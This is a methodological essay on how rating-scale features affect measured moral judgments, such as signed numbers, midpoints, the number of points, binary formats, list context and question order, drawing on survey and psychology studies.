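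Even when a scale has a strong end label, respondents can still compare the act with different things. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse*, a paper on moral judgment, argues that ratings on labelled scales are meaningful only in a relative sense. A dog may be big for a house pet but small for a mammal. Similarly, people who compare a cruel prank with other pranks may give it as bad a rating as other people give a war crime. *Value Entanglement* reduces this problem by defining the lowest point on its slider as the most morally wrong action possible, but respondents still have to imagine that action themselves.

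### The numbers beside the labels

In July 1988, Schwarz and colleagues tested whether the numbers printed on a rating scale affect people's answers. Researchers usually treat these numbers as a convenience for data entry. Interviewers showed 1,032 West German adults a card with an 11-rung ladder and asked how successful they had been in life, from "not at all successful" on the bottom rung to "extremely successful" on the top. The rungs were numbered from 0 to 10 for a random part of the sample and from −5 to +5 for the rest.

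The table shows the answers, with both scales coded from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Numbered 0 to 10 | Numbered −5 to +5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 14% | 4% |
| 5 (the midpoint) | 20% | 9% |
| 6–7 | 34% | 32% |
| 8–10 | 29% | 53% |
| Undecided | 3% | 2% |

The mean was 6.4 with the positive numbers and 7.3 with the signed ones. The paper reports standard deviations of 1.03 and 0.56, but its distribution of answers implies about 1.8 and 1.6. Renumbering the scale moved the mean by about half a standard deviation, using the implied values.

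Schwarz and colleagues attribute the shift to what respondents infer from the numbers. "Not at all successful" seems to mean an absence of success when it labels 0, but outright failure when it labels −5 on a scale with 0 at the midpoint. Someone who has done all right, with no great successes or failures, can choose a low number on the first scale but belongs at 0 or above on the second.

Another explanation is that people do not like to give themselves a negative score. To check this, the researchers had 101 students fill in an anonymous questionnaire about their own or their parents' lives. The signed numbers raised ratings of success from 5.96 to 7.38 for the students and from 7.04 to 8.13 for their parents. If people were avoiding negative scores for themselves, the effect should have been larger for the students' own lives, but the researchers found no such difference in their analysis.

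A third experiment directly tested how people interpret the numbers. Twenty-two students read another person's answer to a survey question and guessed the circumstances behind it. When the person had rated satisfaction with their health at −4 on the signed scale, the students guessed an average of 2.2 doctor visits in the past month. When the person had chosen the equivalent point, 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, the average guess was 1.0.

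*The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* reports a replication in which 299 people interviewed by telephone and 138 who replied by post rated six politicians. Respondents again read the end label as more negative when it came with a negative number. In a further replication in 1995, O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues used labels that were already bipolar, with respondents rating whether television adverts were "much more" or "much less" entertaining than the programmes. Negative numbers raised the ratings there too.

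Signed scales can also lower ratings. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) analysed a survey of more than 3,300 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain. Respondents rated the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive", on a scale numbered either 0 to 10 or −5 to +5. When asked about the effect on people in the world, 82% answered below the midpoint on the signed scale, compared with 71% on the 0 to 10 scale. The signed scale gave lower means on all five questions, by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

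Most of these results could be explained if a zero printed at the midpoint marks a clear border, and people who lean one way place themselves more firmly on their side of it. On this reading, the Germans' ratings rose because most thought they had been fairly successful, and ratings in the climate survey fell because most people expected harm. In both surveys, fewer people chose the midpoint when it was numbered 0 than when it was numbered 5. But the television result fits badly if most viewers found adverts less entertaining than programmes. The layouts also differed, since the climate survey used a horizontal scale instead of a ladder.

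If this reading is right, signed numbers would make condemned acts look worse and accepted acts look better. None of these experiments asked about moral acts, so this remains a conjecture. Schwarz and colleagues recommend numbering a unipolar scale from zero upwards and a bipolar scale from negative to positive, so that the numbers match the intended meaning. Pellegrini and colleagues' scale, with "not at all acceptable" at 0, fits this advice. Brown and colleagues' scale does not, because its ends have opposite labels but its numbers run from 1 to 7.

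The choice of numbers can affect answers even when none of them is negative. Bottoni and Aizpurua describe an experiment by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center on a question about left and right in politics. When Pew renumbered the seven answers from 0–6 to 1–7, fewer people chose the midpoint and more chose the lower end.

### What a midpoint answer means

On the scale of Brown and colleagues, 4 means "neither acceptable nor unacceptable". Four people could give that answer to the vignette about the soldier at the checkpoint for quite different reasons:

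- One has no leaning either way.
- One is torn, because shooting a man on suspicion seems terrible and so does letting a bomb go off.
- One cannot judge without knowing how likely it is that the man has a bomb.
- One thinks the soldier may shoot, but balks at calling a killing "acceptable".

The cut-point model places all of them near the middle of one continuum, which describes the neutral person well. But the torn person has two strong evaluations that conflict, the uninformed person has not reached one, and the person who dislikes the word has a favourable judgment that the labels express badly. New information would also affect them differently. If the vignette said that the man certainly had a bomb, the uninformed person could move to 6, while the person who dislikes the word might stay at 4.

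Brown and colleagues raise a related problem with dilemmas that pit one life against several. These dilemmas put aversion to harm and concern for outcomes at opposite ends of one scale, so researchers cannot tell from a rating which of the two influenced the respondent.

Process dissociation separates concern for outcomes (U) from aversion to harm (D) by comparing harms that serve a greater good with harms that do not. Let p be the share of harms without a greater good that a person rejects, and q the share of harms with a greater good that they reject. Then U = p − q and D = q / (1 − U). Suppose two people each reject 60% of the harms that serve a greater good. The first also rejects 90% of the harms that do not, which gives U = .30 and D = .86. The second rejects 60% of those, which gives U = 0 and D = .60. If a study had used only harms that serve a greater good, both people would have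 had the same score.

*A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, describes a disagreement among survey researchers about whether to offer a midpoint. Some argue that a neutral option gives respondents an easy way to avoid thinking. Others reply that without one, people have to report a leaning they do not have. Respondents treat the centre of an odd-numbered bipolar scale as neutral even when it is unlabelled, so leaving out the label does not resolve the disagreement.

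Including or removing a midpoint can change many people's answers. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* asked Japanese respondents whether AI or a human should decide 46 legal disputes. The first study offered four answers, with no midpoint, because Japanese respondents tend to favour the middle. In a second study with five answers, respondents chose the midpoint 27.2% of the time on average, and a minority chose it for more than half of the disputes. Respondents were not rating moral acts, but in a moral study with a similar rate, removing the midpoint would change about a quarter of the responses.

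### Scales without a midpoint

Carron and colleagues left out the midpoint. If this only removed one possible answer, people with no leaning should split about equally between the two middle options, and the group's average would stay near the centre.

Nagel and Rybak (2017), in *Scale Effects in Moral Relevance Assessment*, found that the number of options on a bipolar scale can affect whether a difference between two cases appears to matter morally. Suppose respondents are asked who has the stronger duty to help an accident victim, a person nearby or a person far away. On a seven-point scale, the middle answer means that both have the same duty, and respondents can infer that the researcher considers this a sensible view. On a six-point scale, every answer favours one person over the other. Respondents may then infer that distance is supposed to matter, look for a reason why it does, and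 mostly favour the same person.

The example is invented, but it illustrates the mechanism Nagel and Rybak propose, in which odd and even scales carry different presuppositions and so change the meaning of the question. Their experiments showed that this can change judgments of moral relevance in kind, not just in degree. They also tested and rejected several explanations that treat the effect as trivial measurement distortion.

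Nagel and Rybak take the findings as evidence that people construct moral judgments on the spot, so the answers need not reflect stable commitments. That may be true, but their account also allows the milder conclusion that even a person with stable views could give different answers on the two scales if the scales amount to different questions.

This is the most direct evidence that a scale's format can change a moral answer, but it concerns comparisons between two cases, while most acceptability items present one act. Using an acceptability scale with an even number of points assumes that the act is either acceptable or unacceptable. That is plausible for pushing a man off a footbridge, but much less so for eating sloppily at home.

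### From forbidden to obligatory

On the scale used by Geipel and colleagues, a person who sees nothing wrong with an act, and no duty to do it, should answer 4, "permissible". It would be a mistake to read that answer as half acceptance.

Alongside the moral dilemmas, Geipel and colleagues asked the Chinese students about a choice between bus and train under time constraints. About 94% approved of the proposed option, yet its mean rating was only 4.99 out of 7. If the scale had ended at "completely acceptable", a reader would take that rating as a sign of moral reservations. On the scale used in the study, 4.99 is above the point for full permission, perhaps because some students thought that a sensible traveller ought to choose the faster option.

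The answers between the labels are also hard to interpret. An act is either forbidden or permitted, so a 2 or 3 has no obvious meaning. Some respondents may mean that the act is mildly prohibited, and others that they doubt whether it is forbidden. A mean of 4 could come from a group that unanimously considers the act permissible or from one split evenly between "forbidden" and "obligatory". To tell these apart, a study has to report the share of people who chose each answer.

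### Labelling every point

Brown and colleagues labelled all seven points of their scale, while Pellegrini and colleagues labelled only the two ends. With labels only at the ends, respondents have to decide for themselves how much acceptance a 5 expresses. A label such as "slightly acceptable" gives everyone the same words, which should make their cut-points more alike. Schwarz and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Krosnick and Berent that found fully labelled scales more reliable, though for survey questions in general rather than moral items.

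Full labelling probably also weakens the influence of the printed numbers. Tourangeau and colleagues proposed in 2007 that respondents give priority to verbal labels, then numbers, then visual layout (summarised by Bottoni and Aizpurua). The mismatch between labels and numbers on Brown and colleagues' scale may therefore do little harm.

Labels do not make the steps between answers equal, but researchers normally put the same number of labels on each side of a bipolar scale. An unequal number would favour one side, unless the researchers already knew where most opinions lay. It is less clear whether this symmetry improves measurement. The literature review cites one analysis that found little or no effect on reliability and validity, and another that found a positive effect.

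### Which end comes first

A researcher has to reverse one set of ratings before comparing acceptability ratings with the agreement ratings in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, the 2010 experiment with four adjectives. Each rating in that set is subtracted from the sum of the lowest and highest numbers on its scale. On the nine-point scale, the mean of 5.81 for "wrong" becomes 10 − 5.81 = 4.19.

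Reversing the numbers does not remove the effect of answer order. *The Impact of Scale Direction on Data Quality* (2025) notes that respondents tend to choose options near the start of a scale, although other experiments find this only on some questions. The tendency would make ratings harsher on a scale that starts with "completely unacceptable" and more lenient on one that starts with "strongly disagree" that the act was wrong. If it moved the mean by 0.2 points on each of two such seven-point scales, the means of two groups with identical judgments would differ by 0.4 points after reversal.

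Agreement items carry another risk because some people tend to agree with any statement. When the statement condemns the act, this tendency makes the ratings harsher and could offset the pull towards the start of the scale. How far the two effects cancel out for moral items is unknown.

The order of the options on the page is also separate from the order of their numbers. Bottoni and Aizpurua list several visual rules of thumb that respondents follow, including that the leftmost or top option comes first and that the top option is the most desirable. A vertical list with "completely unacceptable" at the top conflicts with the second rule. Researchers can measure such effects by randomising the order on the page, as long as each label keeps the same number.

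### Answers off the scale

Some polls offer "not a moral issue" as a separate answer, and some record "it depends". People who give these answers are not counted in the average, and how this changes the average depends on the ratings they would otherwise have given.

Suppose 100 people rate an act from 1 to 7. Forty consider it completely acceptable and answer 7, thirty consider it completely unacceptable and answer 1, and thirty think it is not a moral matter. If the last thirty have to choose a number and pick the midpoint, the mean is 4.30. If they reason that an act outside morality cannot be unacceptable and pick 7, the mean is 5.20. If the researcher lets them answer "not a moral matter" instead of giving a number, the mean of the remaining seventy is 4.43. Adding that option raises the mean by 0.13 if they would otherwise have picked the midpoint, and lowers it by 0.77 if they would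 have picked 7.

Respondents may also choose the midpoint to mean "it depends." For a general question, such as whether lying is acceptable, that is often the most accurate answer, and a scale from "never" to "always" can record it near the middle. For a detailed vignette, it suggests that the respondent needs a fact that the story leaves out. The researcher would learn more by asking what that fact is than by recording a midpoint rating.

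### One view on three scales

Clara, a hypothetical participant, reads the trolley dilemma. She thinks hitting the switch is permitted but not required, and she finds it regrettable because a man dies. The table shows plausible answers from her on three of the scales, each with its equivalent on a range from 0 to 1, where higher numbers mean more acceptance.

| Scale | Clara's reasoning | Answer | Converted |
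|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden to obligatory, 1–7 | The act is permissible, and the scale has a label for exactly that | 4 | .50 |
| Completely unacceptable to completely acceptable, 1–7 | "Completely" sounds callous when a man dies | 5 | .67 |
| Agreement that the act was wrong, 1–9 | It was not wrong, though "strongly disagree" seems too breezy | 2 | .88 |

Clara's view is the same throughout, but her converted answers differ by as much as .38. In the study by Geipel and colleagues, the mean ratings of the trolley and footbridge dilemmas (3.61 and 2.14) differ by .25 after the same conversion. Clara could also defend a 7 on the acceptability scale if she takes "completely acceptable" to mean that nothing forbids the act. A separate question about regret would let her give that answer and still report how she feels about the man's death.

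## How many points the scale has

Researchers record moral judgments on scales that have from two to 101 points. A longer scale lets respondents report finer differences, but this helps only if they can notice those differences and rate them consistently. Most of the benefit is reached by about seven points. A yes/no question records the least detail, but it makes respondents commit to a verdict, which a longer scale lets them avoid.

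### What rounding costs

Suppose a judgment can fall anywhere from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 1 (completely acceptable), and a scale divides this range into k equal categories. Everyone whose judgment falls inside a category gives the same answer, so the researcher's best estimate of each judgment is the middle of its category. With two categories, judgments of .55 and .95 are both recorded as .75.

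Each category is 1/k wide, so the recorded value misses the judgment by at most half that width. If judgments spread evenly across the category, all errors in that range are equally likely, and their variance is

(1/k)² / 12

| Number of answers | Error variance | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | .0208 | .144 |
| 5 | .0033 | .058 |
| 7 | .0017 | .041 |
| 11 | .0007 | .026 |
| 101 | .000008 | .003 |

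Going from two answer options to seven removes 92% of the rounding variance. Going from seven to 101 removes nearly all of the remaining 8%.

The calculation assumes equal categories, an even spread of judgments and a respondent who places each judgment exactly. Judgments are not evenly spread for acts that nearly everyone condemns. On a seven-point scale, the lowest category covers 0 to .14. If respondents place one act at .02 and another at .10, everyone gives both acts a 1, and a larger sample will not separate them. A longer scale could help if respondents use the extra points near the bottom.

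### Why extra points stop helping

People do not place the same judgment at exactly the same point every time. If a respondent's own noise has a standard deviation of s, then away from the ends of the scale the two sources of error add up:

total error variance = s² + (1/k)²/12

If a person's ratings of the same act have a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100 (s = .10), the total error variance from noise and rounding is .0308 with two possible answers, .0117 with seven and .0100 with 101. Going from two answers to seven cuts the variance by 62%, but going from seven to 101 cuts the remainder by only 15%. On a seven-point scale, noise adds more error than rounding once s exceeds .04.

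The benefit of more scale points is smaller still for the mean rating of an act, because people also disagree. If their judgments have a standard deviation of .25, rounding to seven points raises the standard error of a mean from 100 respondents from .0250 to .0253, and recruiting three more people would offset this increase.

Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, studied the same trade-off by simulation. They drew true scores from a normal distribution, added noise, sorted the results into 2 to 100 categories and checked how well the categories preserved the order of the true scores. When the noise did not depend on the number of categories, accuracy rose steeply up to about four to six categories and levelled off between five and ten.

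Sun and colleagues then let the noise grow in proportion to the number of answers, and longer scales began to do harm. The best number was seven when the noise grew slowly, five at a medium rate and four when it grew quickly. The rounding formula comes close to these results. The categories in the simulation divided a range of four standard deviations, and the noise was c·k, with c set to .025, .05 or .10. The total error variance is then

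(4/k)²/12 + (ck)²

This is smallest when k is the fourth root of 4/(3c²), which gives 6.8, 4.8 and 3.4.

The optimum therefore comes from the assumption that a person choosing among 20 answers is ten times as noisy as a person choosing between two. That seems too pessimistic, because a respondent who cannot tell a 13 from a 14 can still tell a 5 from a 15. Measuring how fast noise grows would require experiments with people.

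### Experiments with people

Few studies have directly tested how scale length affects ratings of moral acceptability, and the best evidence comes from other kinds of rating. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects, such as promptness of service, on eleven scales in random order. Ten of the scales had between 2 and 11 numbered answers, and on the eleventh, respondents wrote a number from 0 to 100. Within three weeks, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

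| Number of answers | Retest reliability | Correlation with overall rating of the shop or restaurant | How well the scale let people express their feelings (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .88 | .83 | 18 |
| 5 | .91 | .87 | 64 |
| 7 | .93 | .87 | 69 |
| 9 | .94 | .89 | 73 |
| 11 | .92 | .88 | 73 |
| 101 | .90 | .89 | 79 |

Reliability was significantly lower for the two-point scale than for scales with six to ten points. It was also lower for the 101-point scale than for scales with eight or nine points, but that may be because people wrote a number on the 101-point scale and circled one on the others. The scales' correlations with the overall rating did not differ significantly. People felt the two-point scale hardly let them express themselves, and found the 101-point scale the hardest to use.

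Scores on the seven-point and 101-point scales correlated at .96, so the 94 extra answer options barely changed who gave high ratings and who gave low ones. This fits the rounding argument, although the scales probably looked more alike than they are because respondents answered the same five questions eleven times in one sitting and could repeat their earlier answers.

Other experiments gave somewhat different results. In one, described on the World Bank's development blog, 360 students rated 60 statements on scales with 2 to 19 answer options, then again three weeks later. Reliability did not depend on the number of options. But if the researchers tested every length in that range, only about 20 students used each scale, too few to detect a difference as small as the one between .88 and .94.

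Researchers have also compared short scales with a line on which respondents mark any point, and the results conflict. The psychologist Leonard Simms, quoted in University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), complained that researchers had chosen answer options largely on the basis of "lore". He and his co-workers gave people a personality questionnaire in both formats, and the six-option version did better than the line on several measures of validity. Sun and colleagues, who summarise that result, also describe a 2024 experiment in which people reported their feelings six times a day for two weeks. In that experiment the line did better than a seven-point scale, because its ratings correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health problems.

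### Longer scales and personal habits

A far larger test used the European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples across Europe. Revilla, Saris and Krosnick (2009), in *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales*, analysed data from more than 45,000 people in 23 countries. Respondents said how far they agreed with statements on immigration, their own lives and openness to the future. About an hour later, they answered questions on the same topics in a randomly assigned format.

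Revilla and colleagues repeated several questions in several formats, which let them split each answer into the person's opinion, random error and a "method effect", the person's habitual way of using that format. They defined quality as the share of the variation in answers that comes from opinion. It fell from .53 with five answer options to .39 with seven and .38 with eleven. Random error hardly changed, so the drop came from the method effect, apparently because a longer scale leaves more room for people to interpret the options differently.

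A retest cannot detect this problem, because someone who always avoids the top of the scale will avoid it again three weeks later and look consistent. The habit can also make two opinions seem more closely related than they are. Revilla and colleagues gave an example in which the true correlation is .40. With typical figures from their data, a researcher would observe .39 on the five-point scale and .48 on the seven-point scale, but .32 of that .48 would come from habits that affect both answers.

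The comparison is seriously flawed because the five-point scales had a label on every answer, while the longer ones had labels only at the ends. Revilla and colleagues used an earlier estimate of the effect of full labelling to calculate that a fully labelled seven-point scale would have a quality of .42, still well below .53. But other studies disagree about the effect of labels, and Revilla and colleagues concede that labelling could explain the entire difference.

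The result also applies only to agree–disagree questions. Most acceptability items are item-specific, which means their answers name the property being rated, as "slightly acceptable" does. For such items, *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* cites studies in which data quality rose as scales went from seven to eleven points. *An overview of the scales' characteristics*, a review of ten major social surveys, recommends six to eleven answers for item-specific questions and at most five for agree–disagree questions. By that advice, a seven-point acceptability scale is sensible, and the nine-point agreement scale in the experiment on moral adjectives was too long.

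### Round numbers and sliders

People who can choose any number from 0 to 100 tend to pick multiples of 5, a pattern called heaping. Someone who answers only in tens is in effect using an 11-point scale, and someone who uses only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 is using a five-point scale. When ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rounding variance for the five-point scale is about .005, hundreds of times the figure for a true 101-point scale.

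Heaping usually changes a mean very little, because people round up as well as down. It matters more when researchers count how many ratings fall on one side of a cutoff. Suppose 40 people rate an act below 50, 20 rate it at exactly 50 and 40 rate it higher. A researcher who counts ratings above 50 as acceptance will report 40%, and one who counts ratings of 50 or more will report 60%.

Small differences in position on a line may also mean little when we compare one person with another. Sun and colleagues cite a study of arthritis patients who rated their pain both in words and on a line. Patients who chose the same word marked widely different points, and the ranges for neighbouring words overlapped. If moral ratings behave the same way, a 62 from one person and a 68 from another are weak evidence that the two disagree.

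Many online studies use a slider, a marker that respondents drag along a line. Sliders seem about as reliable as buttons, but a researcher may be unable to tell a marker left untouched at its starting point from a real answer. *A classification of response scale characteristics* describes a study in which more answers were missing, and response styles had more influence, when the marker started in the middle or on the right than when it started on the left. Respondents may also avoid the starting point. In an experiment on moral statements, described below, the slider started at the centre and respondents almost never finished there. Researchers can prevent both problems by showing no marker until the respondent clicks on the line.

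### What a yes/no question hides

Nearly everyone would call both murder and an ordinary lie wrong, so a yes/no question gives the two acts almost the same result. Carron and colleagues offered six possible answers instead of two to capture more nuance in people's responses to dilemmas.

How much detail a yes/no question loses depends on how far the act lies from the cut-point between the two answers. In the cut-point model, let the average judgment μ lie at a distance d from a known cut-point. Compared with a researcher who could observe the judgments directly, one who sees only yes or no needs more respondents to estimate μ equally well, by a factor of

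p(1 − p) / φ(d)²

where p is the share who say yes and φ(d) is the height of the standard normal curve at d. If half the respondents say yes, the factor is about 1.6. If 16% say yes it is 2.3, and if 2% say yes it is 8.4. A yes/no question therefore works fairly well for the trolley dilemma, which splits opinion, and badly for comparing two acts that almost everyone condemns.

A yes-or-no question gets a verdict from each respondent. On a seven-point scale, a respondent can choose the midpoint and take no side, or choose "slightly acceptable" and leave it unclear whether they would let the act happen. Researchers can also report that 57% call an act permissible without assuming anything about the distance between labels, which they must do to interpret a mean of 3.61. But a yes from someone who barely leans that way looks the same as a yes from someone who is certain.

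### The same moral questions in both formats

Geipel and colleagues asked the same 152 Chinese students both kinds of question, and the two formats led to the same conclusion. Reading in English made judgments of the footbridge push less harsh but had no significant effect on judgments of the trolley dilemma.

The ratings gave much stronger evidence, though. For the footbridge dilemma, the yes/no answers gave a p-value of .044 and the seven-point ratings one below .001. With the same percentages but only 140 students, a study that used only the yes/no question would have found no significant effect at the usual .05 threshold. The yes/no question would have needed roughly eight or nine times as many students to match the strength of evidence from the ratings. Most students said no in both languages, and yes/no answers cannot show a partial shift from "forbidden" towards "permissible". Some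 of the larger effect on the ratings could still come from students using the scale differently in a foreign language.

A stricter test is whether individuals give the same verdict in both formats. In *Paradigm constraints on moral decision-making dynamics* (2023), Gautheron, Quinton and colleagues had French students judge 60 moral statements with a computer mouse. In the binary format students could click only "strongly disagree" or "strongly agree", at opposite sides of the screen, while in the continuous format they could click anywhere between the two. The 103 students in the first study and 65 in the second each judged every statement in both formats.

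In the continuous format, students placed 44% of their answers in the first study and 52% in the second outside the areas that the binary format allowed. When Gautheron and colleagues split the continuous answers at the middle and compared them with the binary ones, 15% of verdicts differed in the first study and 17% in the second.

The format did not cause all of these reversals. Even among continuous answers near the ends of the scale, 11% and 12% changed sides. Those answers were far from the midpoint, so mistakes and haste are more likely reasons than a small shift in judgment. The students had to keep the mouse moving while they read, and each statement also appeared in a version with the opposite wording, which is easy to misread. The reported percentages imply that about one in five of the more moderate answers changed sides. The cut-point model predicts this, because a little noise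 can carry a judgment across a nearby cut-point. Most verdicts stayed the same, but a yes or no is less dependable from someone with a mild opinion than from someone with a strong one.

A researcher can ask for a verdict first and then ask how strongly the person holds it. Survey researchers call this branching, and some studies have found that it gives better measurements than a single long scale. Asking for the verdict first may also push people towards the ends of the scale. In the first study by Gautheron and colleagues, students who began with the block of binary questions gave more extreme answers overall. In the second study, which mixed the two formats from one statement to the next, the order had no significant effect.

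## How other items, question order and time change a rating

Even when the question and the scale stay the same, respondents fit the scale to the acts on the list, so they rate stealing a hotel towel as worse when it appears among petty misdeeds than among cruelties. The order of the acts also affects ratings, and many people choose a different number when they read the same vignette again a week later.

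### Fitting the scale to the list

People who lift a series of weights and rate each one tend to call the lightest 1, "very light", and the heaviest 7, "very heavy", whatever the weights are. The American psychologist Allen Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes the same habit in ratings of squares, lemonades and facial expressions. Parducci's explanation, range-frequency theory, treats each rating as a compromise between where the item lies between the two extremes of the list and how many other items it outranks:

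J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the proportion of the range that lies below the item, F is the item's percentile rank divided by 100, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The rating is J rescaled to the numbers on the scale.

Suppose w is .5 and a respondent rates an act of severity .5 in one of two lists, each with five acts. F is then the share of the other four acts in that list that are milder.

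| Severities on the list | R | F | J | Rating on a 1–7 severity scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, .1, .2, **.5**, 1 | .50 | .75 | .625 | 4.75 |
| 0, **.5**, .8, .9, 1 | .50 | .25 | .375 | 3.25 |

The ratings of the same act differ by 1.5 points between the two lists, even though both lists have the same extremes. The whole difference comes from the act's rank, since most of the other acts are milder than it in the first list and worse in the second.

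Parducci tested the theory by having participants turn over cards to win small sums and rate their satisfaction with each sum from 1 to 7. Winnings averaged 14 cents in both groups, but they ranged from 1 to 21 cents in the first group, with most near the top, and from 7 to 27 cents in the second, with most near the bottom. The first group's mean rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4, close to the 4.5 and 3.5 that the theory predicts with w = .5. None of the 30 people in the second group had a mean rating as high as 4.5.

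The theory also gives the average of all the ratings in a list:

mean J = .5 + w(S − M)/L

Here S is the average value of the items, M is the midpoint of their range and L is the length of that range. Because the formula contains no absolute level of severity, it implies, taken literally, that an evenly spaced list of war crimes and an evenly spaced list of bad manners would both average 4 out of 7. Researchers therefore cannot compare a mean over many dilemmas, such as Pellegrini and colleagues', with one from a study that used different dilemmas.

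In 1968 Parducci applied the idea to morality, using lists of mild and severe misdeeds. People judged an act more leniently when it appeared among severe ones. In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) had 81 students rate 16 of these misdeeds from 1, "not particularly bad or wrong", to 9, "extremely evil". The mean ratings ranged from 1.21 for keeping a dime found in a telephone booth to 8.05 for poisoning a neighbour's dog because it barks. Pocketing the tip that the previous customer left for the waitress averaged 5.15.

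In a list that contains only the stolen tip and the acts that the students rated as milder, the tip has the highest severity and the highest rank, so J is 1 and respondents should call it "extremely evil". In a list that contains only the tip and worse acts, J is 0 and they should call it "not particularly bad". Real respondents' ratings are unlikely to change that much, because respondents know of other misdeeds and can read the labels. The theory fits best when the researcher controls everything that respondents compare, which is easier for ratings of weights than for ratings of misdeeds.

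People also compare acts with cases they only imagine. In *Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, respondents believed on average that 84% of people illegally downloaded more software than they did. How they thought their downloading ranked against other people's predicted how severe they judged it to be, but the amount they downloaded did not. These comparisons should weaken the influence of the other items on the list, so most moral studies would probably find a smaller gap than the 1.5 points in the example.

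The influence of other items seems to persist even when the response scale has real units. In *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence* (2016), students read five offences one at a time and chose a prison term in months for each, within the range set by Spanish law. One group started with four severe offences and the other with four mild ones. A contrast effect here means that an offence seems less serious after severe ones than after mild ones.

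### Rating one act alone

A researcher could try to avoid these effects by giving each respondent a single act to rate. Respondents then have to supply their own comparison, which may differ from act to act. Birnbaum illustrated this problem in 1999 by asking one group how large the number 9 is and another how large 221 is, on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). The first group gave the higher ratings. Birnbaum attributed this to people comparing 9 with single-digit numbers and 221 with three-digit ones.

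That explanation turned out to be wrong for this example. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (2019) and again got a higher mean for 9 (6.10) than for 221 (4.51). But 60 of the 110 people who rated 9 on this 1-to-10 scale answered "9", apparently because they compared it with the numbers on the scale. On a slider without numbers, 221 had the higher mean (3.79, compared with 2.61 for 9), as it did on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

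Leong and colleagues still found support for the general warning. On the slider, coded from 1 to 10, ratings of size were higher for 9 than for 009 (2.43 against 1.94), and higher for −2 than for 2 (2.37 against 1.58). The leading zeros suggest a comparison with three-digit numbers, and the minus sign suggests one with negative numbers. Participants presumably knew that 2 is larger than −2, but none of them rated both numbers.

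People may rate moral acts in the same way, comparing a cruel prank only with other pranks. In the experiments with numbers, the gap between 9 and 221 was large enough to keep them in the right order on the slider, and the reversals occurred only with numbers that the researchers had chosen to prompt different comparisons. Ratings from separate groups should therefore put very different acts in the right order, but they are less dependable for acts of similar severity and different kinds, such as a betrayal and a theft.

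Having the same people rate every act removes differences between people from the comparison. Greenwald (1976) notes this advantage in *Within-Subjects Designs*, but also warns that earlier items can give respondents practice, alert them to what the study is about or carry over into later answers. Greenwald adds that when each person rates only one item, that item is itself a context.

The two designs can even lead to different conclusions about what people care about. Bartels (2008) had participants evaluate decisions either to harm a resource to prevent a greater harm or to allow the greater harm. When participants evaluated a harmful decision alone, their approval depended on how strongly they endorsed moral rules and whether they tended to think intuitively. When they evaluated both options together, their approval depended on the total harm, not on whether the harm was done or allowed.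 Neither format gives a "true" rating independent of context. Researchers need separate evaluation to study how people react to a news story about one decision, and joint evaluation to study how they choose between policies.

Adding a detail about someone's bad behaviour to a vignette can also change the rating of an act that the researcher meant to hold constant. In four studies, participants blamed a perpetrator more when the story included a negligent bystander, although they expected others to blame the perpetrator less. The researchers concluded that the bystander's fault made the perpetrator's act look worse by comparison. Birnbaum had students give a single rating to a pair of misdeeds, such as pocketing the tip and poisoning the dog. A weighted average of the two separate ratings predicted the pair's rating well (correlations of .94 and .95), but when one misdeed was much worse than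 the other, the pair was rated closer to the worse one than the average predicted.

### Which act comes first

The 2010 experiment with four moral adjectives also varied the order of its three trolley vignettes. Average agreement that the acts were wrong was 3.73 on the nine-point scale when the side-track case, in which someone flips a switch, came first, and 4.90 when it came last. Order explained 7.9% of the variation (generalized eta-squared = .079), far more than the choice of adjective did. Order had a smaller effect on ratings of sloppy eating, which people condemned less when they read about eating in public first (3.46) than when they read about eating in private first (4.01).

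Both trolley averages are below the midpoint of 5, so the order did not move the average from tolerance to condemnation. But the gap of 1.17 points is about 15% of the distance from 1 to 9. Two laboratories that used the same vignettes, rating word and scale could report a difference that large just because one presented the switch case first and the other presented the push case first.

Ratings were harsher overall when the harsher cases came first, which range-frequency theory does not easily explain. If people simply contrasted the cases, the switch should seem milder after the push. A plausible reason for the harsher ratings is that people want to be consistent. Someone who has just said that it is wrong to kill one person to save five may find it awkward to approve of doing so by another method. However, the averages cover all three vignettes, so they do not show which vignettes' ratings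 changed.

Respondents may also worry about how their answers make them look. In seven experiments with 6,075 American adults, people who judged a lesser transgression first readily condemned a worse one more strongly, but people who judged the worse one first often condemned the lesser one just as strongly. The researchers suggest that calling something "less bad" can sound like excusing it. The asymmetry was larger for judgments that implicated moral character, which fits this explanation.

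Other order effects do look like contrast. In five studies, 1,023 participants decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases. The order changed responses to only one case in the pair, and those responses moved away from the response to the preceding case. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount for position will not correct the ratings if order can shift them in either direction and affects only some cases.

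Expertise in philosophy does little to reduce order effects. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral scenarios influenced professional philosophers about as much as other people. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, the effects persisted when the researchers encouraged philosophers to reflect before answering, and even among philosophers who said they already knew the cases.

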